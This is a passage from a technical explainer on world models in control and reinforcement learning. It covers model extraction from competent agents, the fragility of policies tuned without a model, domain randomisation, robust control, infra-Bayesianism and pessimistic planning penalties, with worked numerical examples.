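|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
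|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 5,557 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

The last row shows that for rare events the error can be twice the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without having learned that a 1% risk exists.

Richens and colleagues assume that the system has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and never acts at random. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like the robot's, so the agent does not have to be competent at everything.

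The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, whose goals are all settled by the next step. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic policy that is optimal whatever the transition probability is, so an observer learns nothing about that probability from the policy.

The experiments used a random system with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they grew more accurate as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

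*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may act at random and see only part of the state, provided its failure rate is below one half. The guarantee is weaker, with the largest error rising from 0.105 to about 0.19 for P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1.

The result for partial observation applies even to an agent that cannot tell any two states apart, which seems strange at first. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Once the robot has pressed a button, wandering at random will eventually bring it back to the door, and there is no time limit. Only the first choice requires knowledge of the system. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden probabilities.

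### How much a policy or its values reveal

A policy for one goal contains far less information about the system. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about its system, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The system has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so an observer can learn very little about it from the policy alone.

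An agent's value estimates can reveal more than its choices do. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) treats each estimate as an equation. If the values of an action and of every possible next state are known, the only unknowns are the probabilities of those states. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 0, 5 and 10 for one goal, and the action itself is worth 5, ignoring discounting. The action might always lead to the middle state, or lead to each of the other two half the time. If the three states are worth 0, 10 and 0 for a second goal, the action's value for that goal is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, so knowing this value distinguishes the two cases.

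Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite random system, exact values for as many goals as there are states almost always determine every transition probability. Values for one goal are not enough in general, even if they cover every policy and every discount factor. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state, one goal is almost always enough.

They also extracted models from trained agents. A Reacher agent, which controls a two-jointed arm, learned without a model to reach four positions. Its value estimates had an error equal to 57% of the variance, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.012%. A policy trained entirely inside that model was nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a given joint speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate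 models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

When an excellent model is extracted from poor values, it is hard to say how much of its accuracy came from the agent, because the extraction fits a new model whose form may supply some of that accuracy. Richens and colleagues raise a similar doubt about methods that train a probe to read a network's internal activity, where the world model might be in the agent, the probe or both.

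### Extracted or used

These theorems don't show that the agent uses the extracted model. Suppose an engineer who knows the sticky door's probability computes the robot's best first action for every either-or goal and stores the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its actions in this table meets the theorem's conditions, so an observer can extract P from its choices even though the robot makes no predictions when it acts.

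Richens and colleagues write that they prove a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an earlier theorem on causal models similarly leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally at all. It adds that the goal must be known, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model. Determining whether the agent uses a model requires evidence from inside the agent. Richens and colleagues cite experiments by Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that planning can emerge in model-free agents.

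The theorem's procedure also recovers the true system, within an error bound, which may differ from what the agent takes the system to be. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model. But this result assumes that the agent has a model.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that an agent is competent on all goals. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions deterministically from only the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires competence only up to a chosen depth. But it means that an observer cannot count on ever deeper goals to make the world model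 extracted from such an agent as accurate as desired.

They also show that when an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real system, one can construct a wrong model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent could therefore extract this wrong model and miss the error, because the model would explain everything the agent does.

Lu and colleagues propose to certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The test needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference. The agents also planned with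 a model built from samples, so the experiment cannot show whether a model-free agent would have an implicit model.

### A parallel in tuning language models

Developers who tune language models to human preferences face a similar choice, but the model they may learn predicts reward rather than what happens in the world. In the indirect approach, they train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers and then tune the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model on the comparisons, but its formula still defines an implicit reward, based on how much likelier tuning has made an answer. Skipping the separate model does not by itself remove the error. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that the implicit reward can also be over-optimized, so that answers improve at first and then get worse as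 tuning continues. Shi and colleagues showed in 2025 that either approach can give the better result, depending on whether the class of reward models or the class of policies is misspecified.

### What an explicit model offers an inspector

The methods differ in where their estimates of cost come from, and in how easily an engineer can check them.

| Method | Source of the cost estimate | Model error | How an engineer could check it |
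|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative feedback tuning or REINFORCE on the real system | Measured costs | Avoided | Repeat the trial |
| Q-learning with fresh trials | Rewards and its own later estimates | Partly hidden, but new trials can correct it | Compare estimates with actual returns |
| Planning from recorded experiments | Weighted sums of recordings | Hidden | Calculate YU† |
| Fitting a controller to recordings | The model for which the controller is ideal | Hidden | Work backwards from the controller |
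| Q-learning from a fixed recording | Its own later estimates, including those for untried actions | Hidden | Look for high values on untried actions |
| Certainty equivalence with an identified model | The model | Open to inspection | Test the model's predictions |

Iterative feedback tuning belongs in the first row even though its formula for the slope assumes a linear system. If that assumption leads the engineer to choose poor settings, the next run still measures how well those settings perform.

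For the two linear methods that work from recordings, an engineer can recover the implicit model with a line or two of algebra, then print it and examine it like any other model. Extracting a model from a neural network is harder. The procedure of Letcher and colleagues requires the agent's values and the reward function for each goal, and the procedure of Richens and colleagues requires an agent that accepts long, artificial either-or goals.

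An explicit model lets an engineer check individual predictions before a policy depends on them, and it helps locate the cause of a failure. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues could trace the failures to faulty labels by comparing predicted movements with real ones. A policy trained directly on the same recordings might also have moved too far, but it would have made no separate predictions to compare with the real movements.

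People can have a model and still miss its errors. The Wall model had passed its validation, and its latent states were unlabeled lists of numbers. An inspector also has to know which predictions matter for the policy. World models are much harder to inspect than the hairdryer model, whose four weights an engineer can check for sign and size.

A policy tuned through trials for one goal avoids model error for the system and conditions of those trials, but it contains few predictions that an engineer could test outside them.

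## Why a policy tuned without a model can be fragile

In the doubling system with b = 0.55, the engineer found a gain of 3.64 by trial. A gain of k keeps the loop stable only if b lies between 1/k and 3/k, which for k = 3.64 is about 0.28 to 0.83. Suppose b was low because the heater was worn, and the engineer now installs a new one with b = 1. The closed-loop factor becomes 2 − 3.64 = −1.64, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude by 64% at every step. The gain of 2, which came from the wrong model, would now keep the cost at its minimum of 1.

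The gains of 2 and 3.64 are equally robust to changes in b. Each tolerates values up to 50% above or below the one it suits, which for the gain of 2 means from 0.5 to 1.5. But an engineer who computed the gain from a model has b = 1 written down, and can compare it with a new measurement and recalculate. Although the trials measured the achieved cost correctly, they produced only the number 3.64, with no note that it depends on b being near 0.55.

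### The optimum can lie close to instability

A policy's stability margin is the range of changes it tolerates. When the policy sees the whole state, as in LQR, the optimal policy has a guaranteed margin. In continuous time, it remains stable as long as the input has more than half its expected effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG policies, which have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, have no such guarantee.

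The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to effort, and σ the strength of the system's noise relative to the measurement noise. The designer knows the system exactly and computes the optimal policy. The input's real effect then changes to m times what the Kalman filter assumes. The loop can be stable only if

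1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If q and σ are both 1, the input's effect can grow by at most 5.6%. If both are 1,000, it can grow by at most 0.09%, and the limit approaches zero as q and σ increase further. The filter predicts the state partly from the inputs, so when an input has an unexpected effect, the estimate is wrong and the policy acts on it. Doyle remarked that engineers often raised q or σ believing this would make a design less sensitive.

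### A search that never fits a model

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a direct search would avoid this fragility. They used a version of Doyle's system with a measurement every tenth of a second and with q and σ both set to 1,000. Their policy was a general-purpose rule with two internal numbers and four adjustable settings, none of them derived from the system's equations. They started the search from 30,000 random choices of these settings, took 100 gradient steps from each, and kept the best result.

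| | Optimal LQG policy | Best policy from direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Tolerated change in gain | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Tolerated change in phase | ±0.070° | ±0.331° |

The direct search found a policy that scored 8.3% worse on the control objective and had slightly wider but still tiny stability margins. If a factory tuned this policy on one robot and copied it to others, any robot whose motor was 1.1% stronger would become unstable.

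Venkataraman and Seiler calculated every cost and gradient exactly from the true system instead of running trials. Estimates from trials would approach these exact values with unlimited data. The ranges for the starting settings also included the optimal policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where successful direct tuning leads, but weaker evidence about a search with noisy trials. A more thorough search would have come closer to the optimal policy, and so to its margin of 0.07%.

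The LQG design, which used a perfect model, and the direct search, which fitted no model, both produced a fragile policy because they shared an objective. That objective averages the cost over the noise but always for the same system, so it does not penalize a policy for being close to instability on a slightly different one. The limited measurements also contribute, since the optimal LQR policy, which observes the full state, has good margins under the same kind of objective.

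In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the cost was also a poor guide to the margin. The optimal policy costs 0.0072. Venkataraman and Seiler ran 25 direct searches over a class of policies too simple to include the optimal one. The policies they found all cost between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but the gain increase that each was guaranteed to tolerate ranged from 1.3% to 31%, so an engineer who compared only costs could easily have picked a fragile one.

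### Varying the system during training

Training the policy with more noise can make it less robust. In Doyle's example, the margins shrink as σ grows, as the formula shows. Noise enters the loop from outside, whereas an error in the input's effect multiplies the policy's actions and feeds back to the policy through the measurements.

Venkataraman and Seiler instead varied the control input's effect during training. They multiplied the policy's control input by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −c and c, and looked for the policy with the lowest average cost over both the noise and δ. This method needs no model, and an engineer can use it on a real machine or in a simulator.

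A simpler example shows why varying the conditions during tuning works. Suppose a racing robot's score is its speed, or zero if it skids, and that it skids above 10 metres per second. Tuning brings the speed to just below 10, so the robot will skid if the track becomes slightly wetter. If the limit instead varies evenly between 8 and 12 during tuning, the best average score comes from driving at 8. The robot is then a fifth slower but can cope with a limit that is a fifth lower. Maximising the average score can still produce a policy that sometimes fails. If the limit varies between 5 and 15, the best speed is 7.5, at which the robot skids in a quarter of its runs.

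Venkataraman and Seiler set c to 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and ran the search 20 times at each level for Doyle's system. Higher levels gave wider margins but worse performance, as they also did for the flexible aircraft. The engineer can therefore use c to choose how much performance to give up for robustness, although the method does not estimate how much the real system will change.

### A pendulum with nine extra grams

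Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, tuned controllers directly on a real machine and then changed the machine. They used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor keeps a rod upright by swinging the horizontal arm the rod is attached to. They set the controller's four gains with 70 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try.

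They tuned one controller for reward alone and another for both reward and gain margin, then tested each five times in every condition. Both kept the pendulum up with 5 extra grams on it. With 9 extra grams, the controller tuned for reward alone failed every time, after about four seconds on average, and the one tuned for both never failed. The result was the same with 10 extra grams and a pendulum 8 centimetres longer. With 5 extra grams and added noise in the motor and sensors, neither failed, and the controller tuned for reward alone performed slightly better.

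A bad simulator cannot have caused these failures, because the experiment didn't use one. But it included only one controller of each kind, so it gives little evidence about how often direct tuning produces a fragile policy.

To measure the margin without a model, Turchetta and colleagues multiplied the controller's output by a factor below 1 and checked whether the pendulum stayed up. They repeated this with other factors, halving the search range each time, to find the smallest one that worked. That factor shows how much the policy's input to the system can weaken before the policy fails. Finding it requires bringing the system to the point of failure, which is acceptable for a small pendulum but not for a distillation column.

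### From simulator to robot

Many robot policies learn by trial and error in a simulator, so they face a change of conditions as soon as they run on the robot. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this change on two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They fitted the simulator's parameters to recorded flights and trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. They trained some policies with only the fitted parameters and others with parameters that varied at random by up to 10, 20 or 30%, which is called domain randomisation.

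Each policy then flew its own drone around a course of gates in three 12-second flights. The table shows how many gates each policy passed in these flights and in simulated flights from the same starting conditions.

| Randomisation | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
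| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |

The policies trained without randomisation earned the highest rewards in the simulator, so an engineer who relied on simulated results would have chosen the ones that failed in reality. The simulator's errors only partly explain these failures, because all the policies for a given drone learned from the same fitted parameters, and the ones trained with some variation around those parameters flew well.

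Randomisation helps only within the range it covers. Ferede and colleagues tested policies trained for one drone in the simulator of the other. Each policy crashed in at least 99.8% of 1,000 flights, even if it had trained with 30% randomisation. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one, a difference that 30% randomisation doesn't cover. A policy trained on a range that included both drones flew both real drones. It passed 46 gates with the larger drone and 31 with the smaller one, fewer than the specialised policies trained with randomisation passed with the smaller drone.

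*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a robot that races on mountain trails. On the hardest trails in the simulator, a policy trained without randomisation survived 88% of runs, compared with 78% for one trained with it. But on the real robot, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

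Too much variation in training can also make a policy perform worse. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports that a small quadcopter held its height less accurately when its policy had trained with little randomisation, and performed much worse when it had trained with too much. The paper recommends randomising quantities such as mass and thrust by 10 to 20%.

### Whether a model would have helped

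A defender of direct tuning can reply that model-based policies are fragile in the same way if the designer optimises them for a single model. The LQG policy, for example, had even narrower margins than the policy from the direct search. Model error can also degrade a planner more than a trained policy. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) compares the two on the arm of a heavy machine, using the same dynamic model for both. After the move from the simulator to the real arm, the planner's success rate fell drastically, while a policy trained with PPO still reached nearly all of 100 targets within one of the tolerances tested. The trained policy may have done better because it averages its behaviour over situations that the model represents poorly.

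Skipping the model does not make a fragile system easier to learn to control, either. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a limit for every method that turns recordings into a fixed linear policy, whether or not it fits a model. With N recorded runs, the average excess cost in the worst case among systems close to the real one is at least

tr(H F⁻¹) / (4N)

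once N is large enough. F measures how much information each run contains about the unknown parameters, and H measures how steeply the cost rises if the policy suits slightly wrong ones. Certainty equivalence approaches twice this limit, so with enough data no direct method can do much better.

Lee and colleagues apply the limit to a system like Doyle's, in which the input's effect is unknown. They use one number, s, for both the penalty on effort and the variance of the measurement noise. As s approaches zero, H grows roughly as 2,048/s^1.5, while F approaches a constant if a fixed stabilising policy collects the data. Reducing s by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the data needed by about 1,000.

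That limit does not apply to policies that keep changing while they run, and continued tuning is the stronger part of the defence. Suppose b in the doubling system rises from 0.55 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the engineer updates the gain once by iterative feedback tuning after each step. If the runs are long enough for the noise to average out, the gain falls from 3.64 to about 2, and the cost stays within about 3% of its minimum.

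Robots can likewise go on learning after they leave the simulator, but the change is sudden. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) cites an earlier study in which soft actor-critic, a common model-free method, performed worse after the move. Further training can help only if the robot survives that period. In the doubling system, if b jumps from 0.55 to 1, the next run is unstable, and the engineer needs another gain that works before tuning can continue.

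## Keeping the model and allowing for its errors

An engineer whose model gives a range for b can choose such a gain in advance. In the doubling system, a gain of 2.67 works for any b from 0.5 to 1. Trial and error is therefore not the only option when a model is wrong in detail. The engineer can also plan for many models at once, stay where the model is reliable, fit the model for its purpose, or correct it in the situations its plans lead to.

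### Planning for a set of models

Robust control means looking for one policy that works acceptably for every model in a set. The cautious LQR design by Dean and colleagues is an example.

The performance lost by allowing for model errors depends on the size of the set. Suppose a new heater has b = 1 and the engineer wants protection against wear. For each lower limit on b, the table gives the gain with the lowest worst-case cost.

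| Lowest b allowed for | Gain | Cost on a new heater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.35 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 2.86 | 3.77 |
| 0.35 | 2.96 | 13.8 |

The cost is the same at both ends of the range, so the last column also shows the highest cost the engineer can expect. Allowing for b = 0.7 adds little to the cost. Allowing for b = 0.4 nearly quadruples it, on a heater that may never wear that much, and if b could be as low as a third, no fixed gain would work. Engineers call such caution "conservatism" and can reduce it by collecting data to shrink the set, but more data reduce only variance error. If the model class is misspecified, the usual confidence ranges leave out the bias, and the engineer has to judge its size some other way.

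A set can also stop containing the real system once the policy changes. In the resistor heater, whose warming is the square of the voltage, warming rises at a rate of 2 to 4 degrees per volt between one and two volts. A policy designed for that range of rates is robust there. If it takes the heater to five volts, the rate is 10 degrees per volt, far outside the set. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2024) point out in *Data-conforming data-driven control* that a new controller can move a nonlinear system to conditions that invalidate the set the controller was designed for.

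On the other hand, the bounds that define a set of models can hold for a system that none of those models describes. If b changes at every step in response to the state but stays between 0.5 and 1, no model with fixed a and b describes the system. The gain of 2.67 still keeps the cost at or below 1.8, because the closed-loop factor stays between −0.67 and 0.67.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have built a theory of learning on this property of sets. It belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent in the real world cannot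 meet this assumption. The world contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents, so the agent cannot compute an exact description of it.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, it may specify only that every other bit in a sequence is 0. The hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions with this property. The agent rates a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, as if an opponent, called Murphy, picked the worst distribution for that policy. If the real system's distribution is in the set, the policy's expected reward is at least as high as its rating.

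Robust control usually starts from one given set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent considers many and learns which ones fit. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set can describe the people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them before. Formally, a model M assigns to each action a a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations o, and the action's rating is

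f(a) = min E[r(a, o)], taken over the distributions in M(a)

Regret over T rounds is T times the highest rating minus the agent's expected total reward. The system may choose a different distribution from M(a) in each round, and the choice may depend on earlier rounds. Several models can be true at once, since a vague statement and a precise one may both hold. An agent with low regret against all its models earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

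The theory needs extra mathematical structure to handle learning from observations. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent has decided to say "tails" when it sees tails.

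| Answer when the coin shows heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, saying "tails" has the better worst case. Once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two look equally good to an agent that forgets the tails outcome. To stick to its plan, the agent must remember what it expected to earn if the coin had landed tails, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore includes such a number with each distribution.

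Learning can also take many runs and a lot of computation. For a system with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T runs is at most about H√(S³AT), apart from constants and logarithms. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the bound is 2,000√T, which guarantees an average regret per run below 1 only after about four million runs. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T.

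A worst-case guarantee can also be too low to be useful. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 essay, concluded that the approach was plausible but that the general guarantees researchers could then prove were "pretty weak". Appel and Kosoy's bounds are stronger, but they still compare the agent with the worst case its model allows. The newer introduction *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a use closer to engineering practice. An agent can group many states into one, treat the details inside each group as unknown, and still have a guarantee for the full system. So far only theorems support infra-Bayesianism, and nobody has shown that it makes planning with a large world model safer.

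### Staying where the model is good

A planner can instead keep its single model and avoid the places where that model is unreliable. It replaces the reward with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for state s and action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument behind the simulation lemma shows how large the penalty must be to give a guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's next-state distribution is within d(s, a) of the true one. An error at one step can raise the predicted value by at most γd(s, a)/(1 − γ). If the planner subtracts that amount from the reward at every step, no policy's value in the model can exceed its real value.

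The agent's model predicts that it will never leave a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the agent actually has a 1% chance of falling at each step. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.99 per step, which cuts the predicted value of the risky option from 100 to 1. The agent now correctly prefers the safe option worth 75, but it would also prefer a safe option worth only 30, even though the risky one is actually worth 50.3. A smaller λ makes the agent less cautious, but the guarantee no longer holds.

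The agent does not know d, so it needs a stand-in. A common one comes from an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. MOPO (Yu and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty based on the ensemble's estimates of its uncertainty. MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) ends an imagined run with a low reward when the models disagree too much. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have found such penalties critical when an agent learns from fixed recordings. A penalty can harm an agent that can collect new data, because it discourages the agent from visiting the places where it most needs data.

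The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose many engineers each fit a proportional heater model to their own resampling of 1,000 readings, half at one volt and half at two, from a thermometer with a typical error of half a degree. They all estimate about 1.8 degrees per volt. Their predictions at five volts typically differ from the average by only 0.07 degrees, but all are off by about 16 degrees. More readings would bring the models closer together without making them more accurate. Disagreement measures variance error and misses any bias that the models share through their form or their data. For example, the faulty labels in the Wall recordings would bias every model trained on them.

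### Shorter plans

Another precaution is to plan over a shorter horizon. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that when a model is learned from limited data, planning with a lower discount factor than the true one can produce a better policy. They compare planning over a long horizon to overfitting, because a higher discount factor increases the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal. The best planning horizon gets longer as the amount of data grows.

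Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or follow a 50-step route to a reward of 2. At γ = 0.99, the route's predicted value under the model is 1.21. In reality the agent has a 2% chance of getting permanently lost at each step, so the route is worth 0.44. If the agent plans with γ = 0.95, the route's predicted value falls to 0.15 and the agent correctly takes the immediate reward.

Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 has the same effect on this plan as assuming an extra 4% chance of losing everything at each step. The agent applies this pessimism everywhere, so it would also reject a route that the model predicted perfectly. An ensemble penalty is more selective, but a short horizon still helps if all the models share an error. In a robot-control task, Eysenbach and colleagues found that their method performed steadily worse as they lengthened the imagined runs, which gives some support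 for short horizons.

### Control that keeps to the data

Ramadan and colleagues apply a penalty of this kind to LQR. A linear model predicts the same behaviour everywhere, so nothing in the ordinary calculation keeps the new policy near the recorded states. They therefore minimise

tr(QΣ) + tr(RKΣKᵀ) + λ‖Σ − Σ_data‖²

The first two terms are the usual cost. The matrix Σ describes how widely the state would vary under the new policy, according to the model, and Σ_data describes how widely it varied in the recording.

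Ramadan and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with two state variables. The system is linear except for one term, which adds one-ninth of the square of the second variable to the first. An initial controller kept the second variable small, so the 500 recorded steps looked almost linear. They then fitted a linear model, computed a new controller and ran it for 2,000 steps. They counted a run as stable if both variables stayed within 50. Over 1,000 repetitions, the certainty-equivalent controller was stable in 23.4% of runs. With λ at 20, 100 and 1,000, the share rose to 83.7%, 93.2% and 98.5%.

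The gains may explain this. The initial controller multiplied the second variable by −9, while in one instance the certainty-equivalent controller multiplied it by only −2.03. This weaker gain seemed sufficient in the linear model, but it let the variable grow large enough for its square to matter. With λ = 1,000, the gain was −4.42.

In a second system, the effect of the input also depended on the state. The certainty-equivalent controller was stable in 15.1% of runs, and penalising changes in the state's distribution raised this only to about 45%. Also penalising changes in the inputs that went with each state raised it to 99.7%. The gain on the second variable was then −8.5, so the method had almost returned to the engineer's existing controller. The engineer can lower λ to move away from the old policy in small steps, collecting new data after each one, but needs a safe policy to start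 from.

### Fitting the model for its use

A wrong model can be as good as a true one for a single purpose. Closed-loop identification with cautious updates tends to find such models. For example, refitting brought the proportional heater model close to 3 degrees per volt, which is right for a target of 9 degrees. But for a target of 16 degrees, a model with 3 degrees per volt leads to a choice of 5.33 volts, and the heater then produces 28.4 degrees.

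Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a general form in 2020, which they call value equivalence. Suppose the planner will use a model only to evaluate certain policies with certain value functions. The model is value equivalent to the real system if, for each of those policies π and value functions v, it gives the same result for

r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′)

in every state. It need not predict the next state correctly, only the average value of the next state. This can let a small model plan as well as an exact one, because it can ignore details that do not affect value. MuZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess and other games, learns a model of this kind.

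A value-equivalent model can leave out details that matter for the next goal. In the earlier example with three states worth 0, 5 and 10, a model that replaces a certain 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10 is value equivalent for the first goal, but it values the action at 0 instead of 10 for the second. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions to the list rules out more and more models, until only the exact one is left.

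### Training the model and policy together

Eysenbach and colleagues go further and train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity, which is a lower bound on the real reward. In its simplest form, the bound is

log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log(p/q)]

where R is the total reward from a course of events, p the real probability of those events under the policy, and q the probability according to the model. The last term penalises events that the model makes more likely than they are.

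Suppose an action earns 3 or 1 with equal probability, so its true average is 2. The model that maximises the bound multiplies each true probability by the reward and rescales, so it gives the reward of 3 a probability of three quarters instead of one half. Taken alone, this model would predict an average of 2.5, which is too high. With the correction term, the right-hand side of the bound is exactly log 2, the log of the true average.

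The agent does not know p, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's, and use the classifier's odds to estimate p/q. In one test, they forced the model to make the same predictions for every state in a 3×3 block of a grid, which blurred the obstacles. The agent with the correction avoided areas where the model was inaccurate and reached its goal, while the agent without it tried to go through a wall.

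The bound holds only if the classifier is perfect. The correction also discouraged exploration and lowered performance on more complex robot tasks, so Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. That version learned better than MBPO, an established model-based method, on all four manipulation tasks, and better than a model-free method on two of them. It did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks. These results support the new training method, but the bound doesn't apply to the version that produced them.

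An optimistic model could be a poor starting point for another task. In a simulated pushing task, the learned model made a puck drift towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, which would mislead if the next task were to keep the puck away. Eysenbach and colleagues tested for such harm in a small grid and found that the optimistic model sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original and did not slow it on dissimilar ones.

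### Correcting the model where the planner goes

If a plan leads to situations the data doesn't cover, the agent can carry it out and add the result to the training set. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2012 that repeating this can produce a nearly optimal policy even when the model class does not contain the real system. The proof requires that the agent also collect data from a good range of other situations, and that some model in the class fit all the data well. The proportional heater model does not meet the second condition when the voltages vary much.

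Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tried this on the world model DINO-WM. Their planner calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal, then adjusts all the actions together and repeats. This search takes about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method, but it had been less successful. The model's errors were larger on the plans it produced than on the recorded trajectories.

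They tested two ways of retraining the model. In "online world modeling", they ran the planner's action sequences in a simulator, recorded the resulting states, and trained the model on them. "Adversarial world modeling" needs no simulator. It shifts each recorded action and latent state slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to still predict the original next state. The table gives the success rates with replanning, over 50 problems per task.

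| Planner and model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner, original model | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Gradient planner, retrained on its own plans | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Gradient planner, adversarial training | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Retraining on the planner's own trajectories made the model more accurate on such trajectories, but raised success on only one of the three tasks. The planner therefore had another problem besides the model's errors outside its training data. The predicted cost changed so unevenly from one action sequence to the next that the search got stuck in poor solutions. Adversarial training smoothed the predicted cost and, on Reacher, raised success from 42% to 76%, compared with 66% for the cross-entropy method on the original model.

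With 50 problems per task, a difference of a few percentage points means little, but most of the gains from adversarial training are much larger. The method introduces its own bias, because it trains the model to ignore the small differences in state that slightly different actions cause. Success fell significantly when Parthasarathy and colleagues made the shifts to the latent states too large.

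### Choosing between a model and direct tuning

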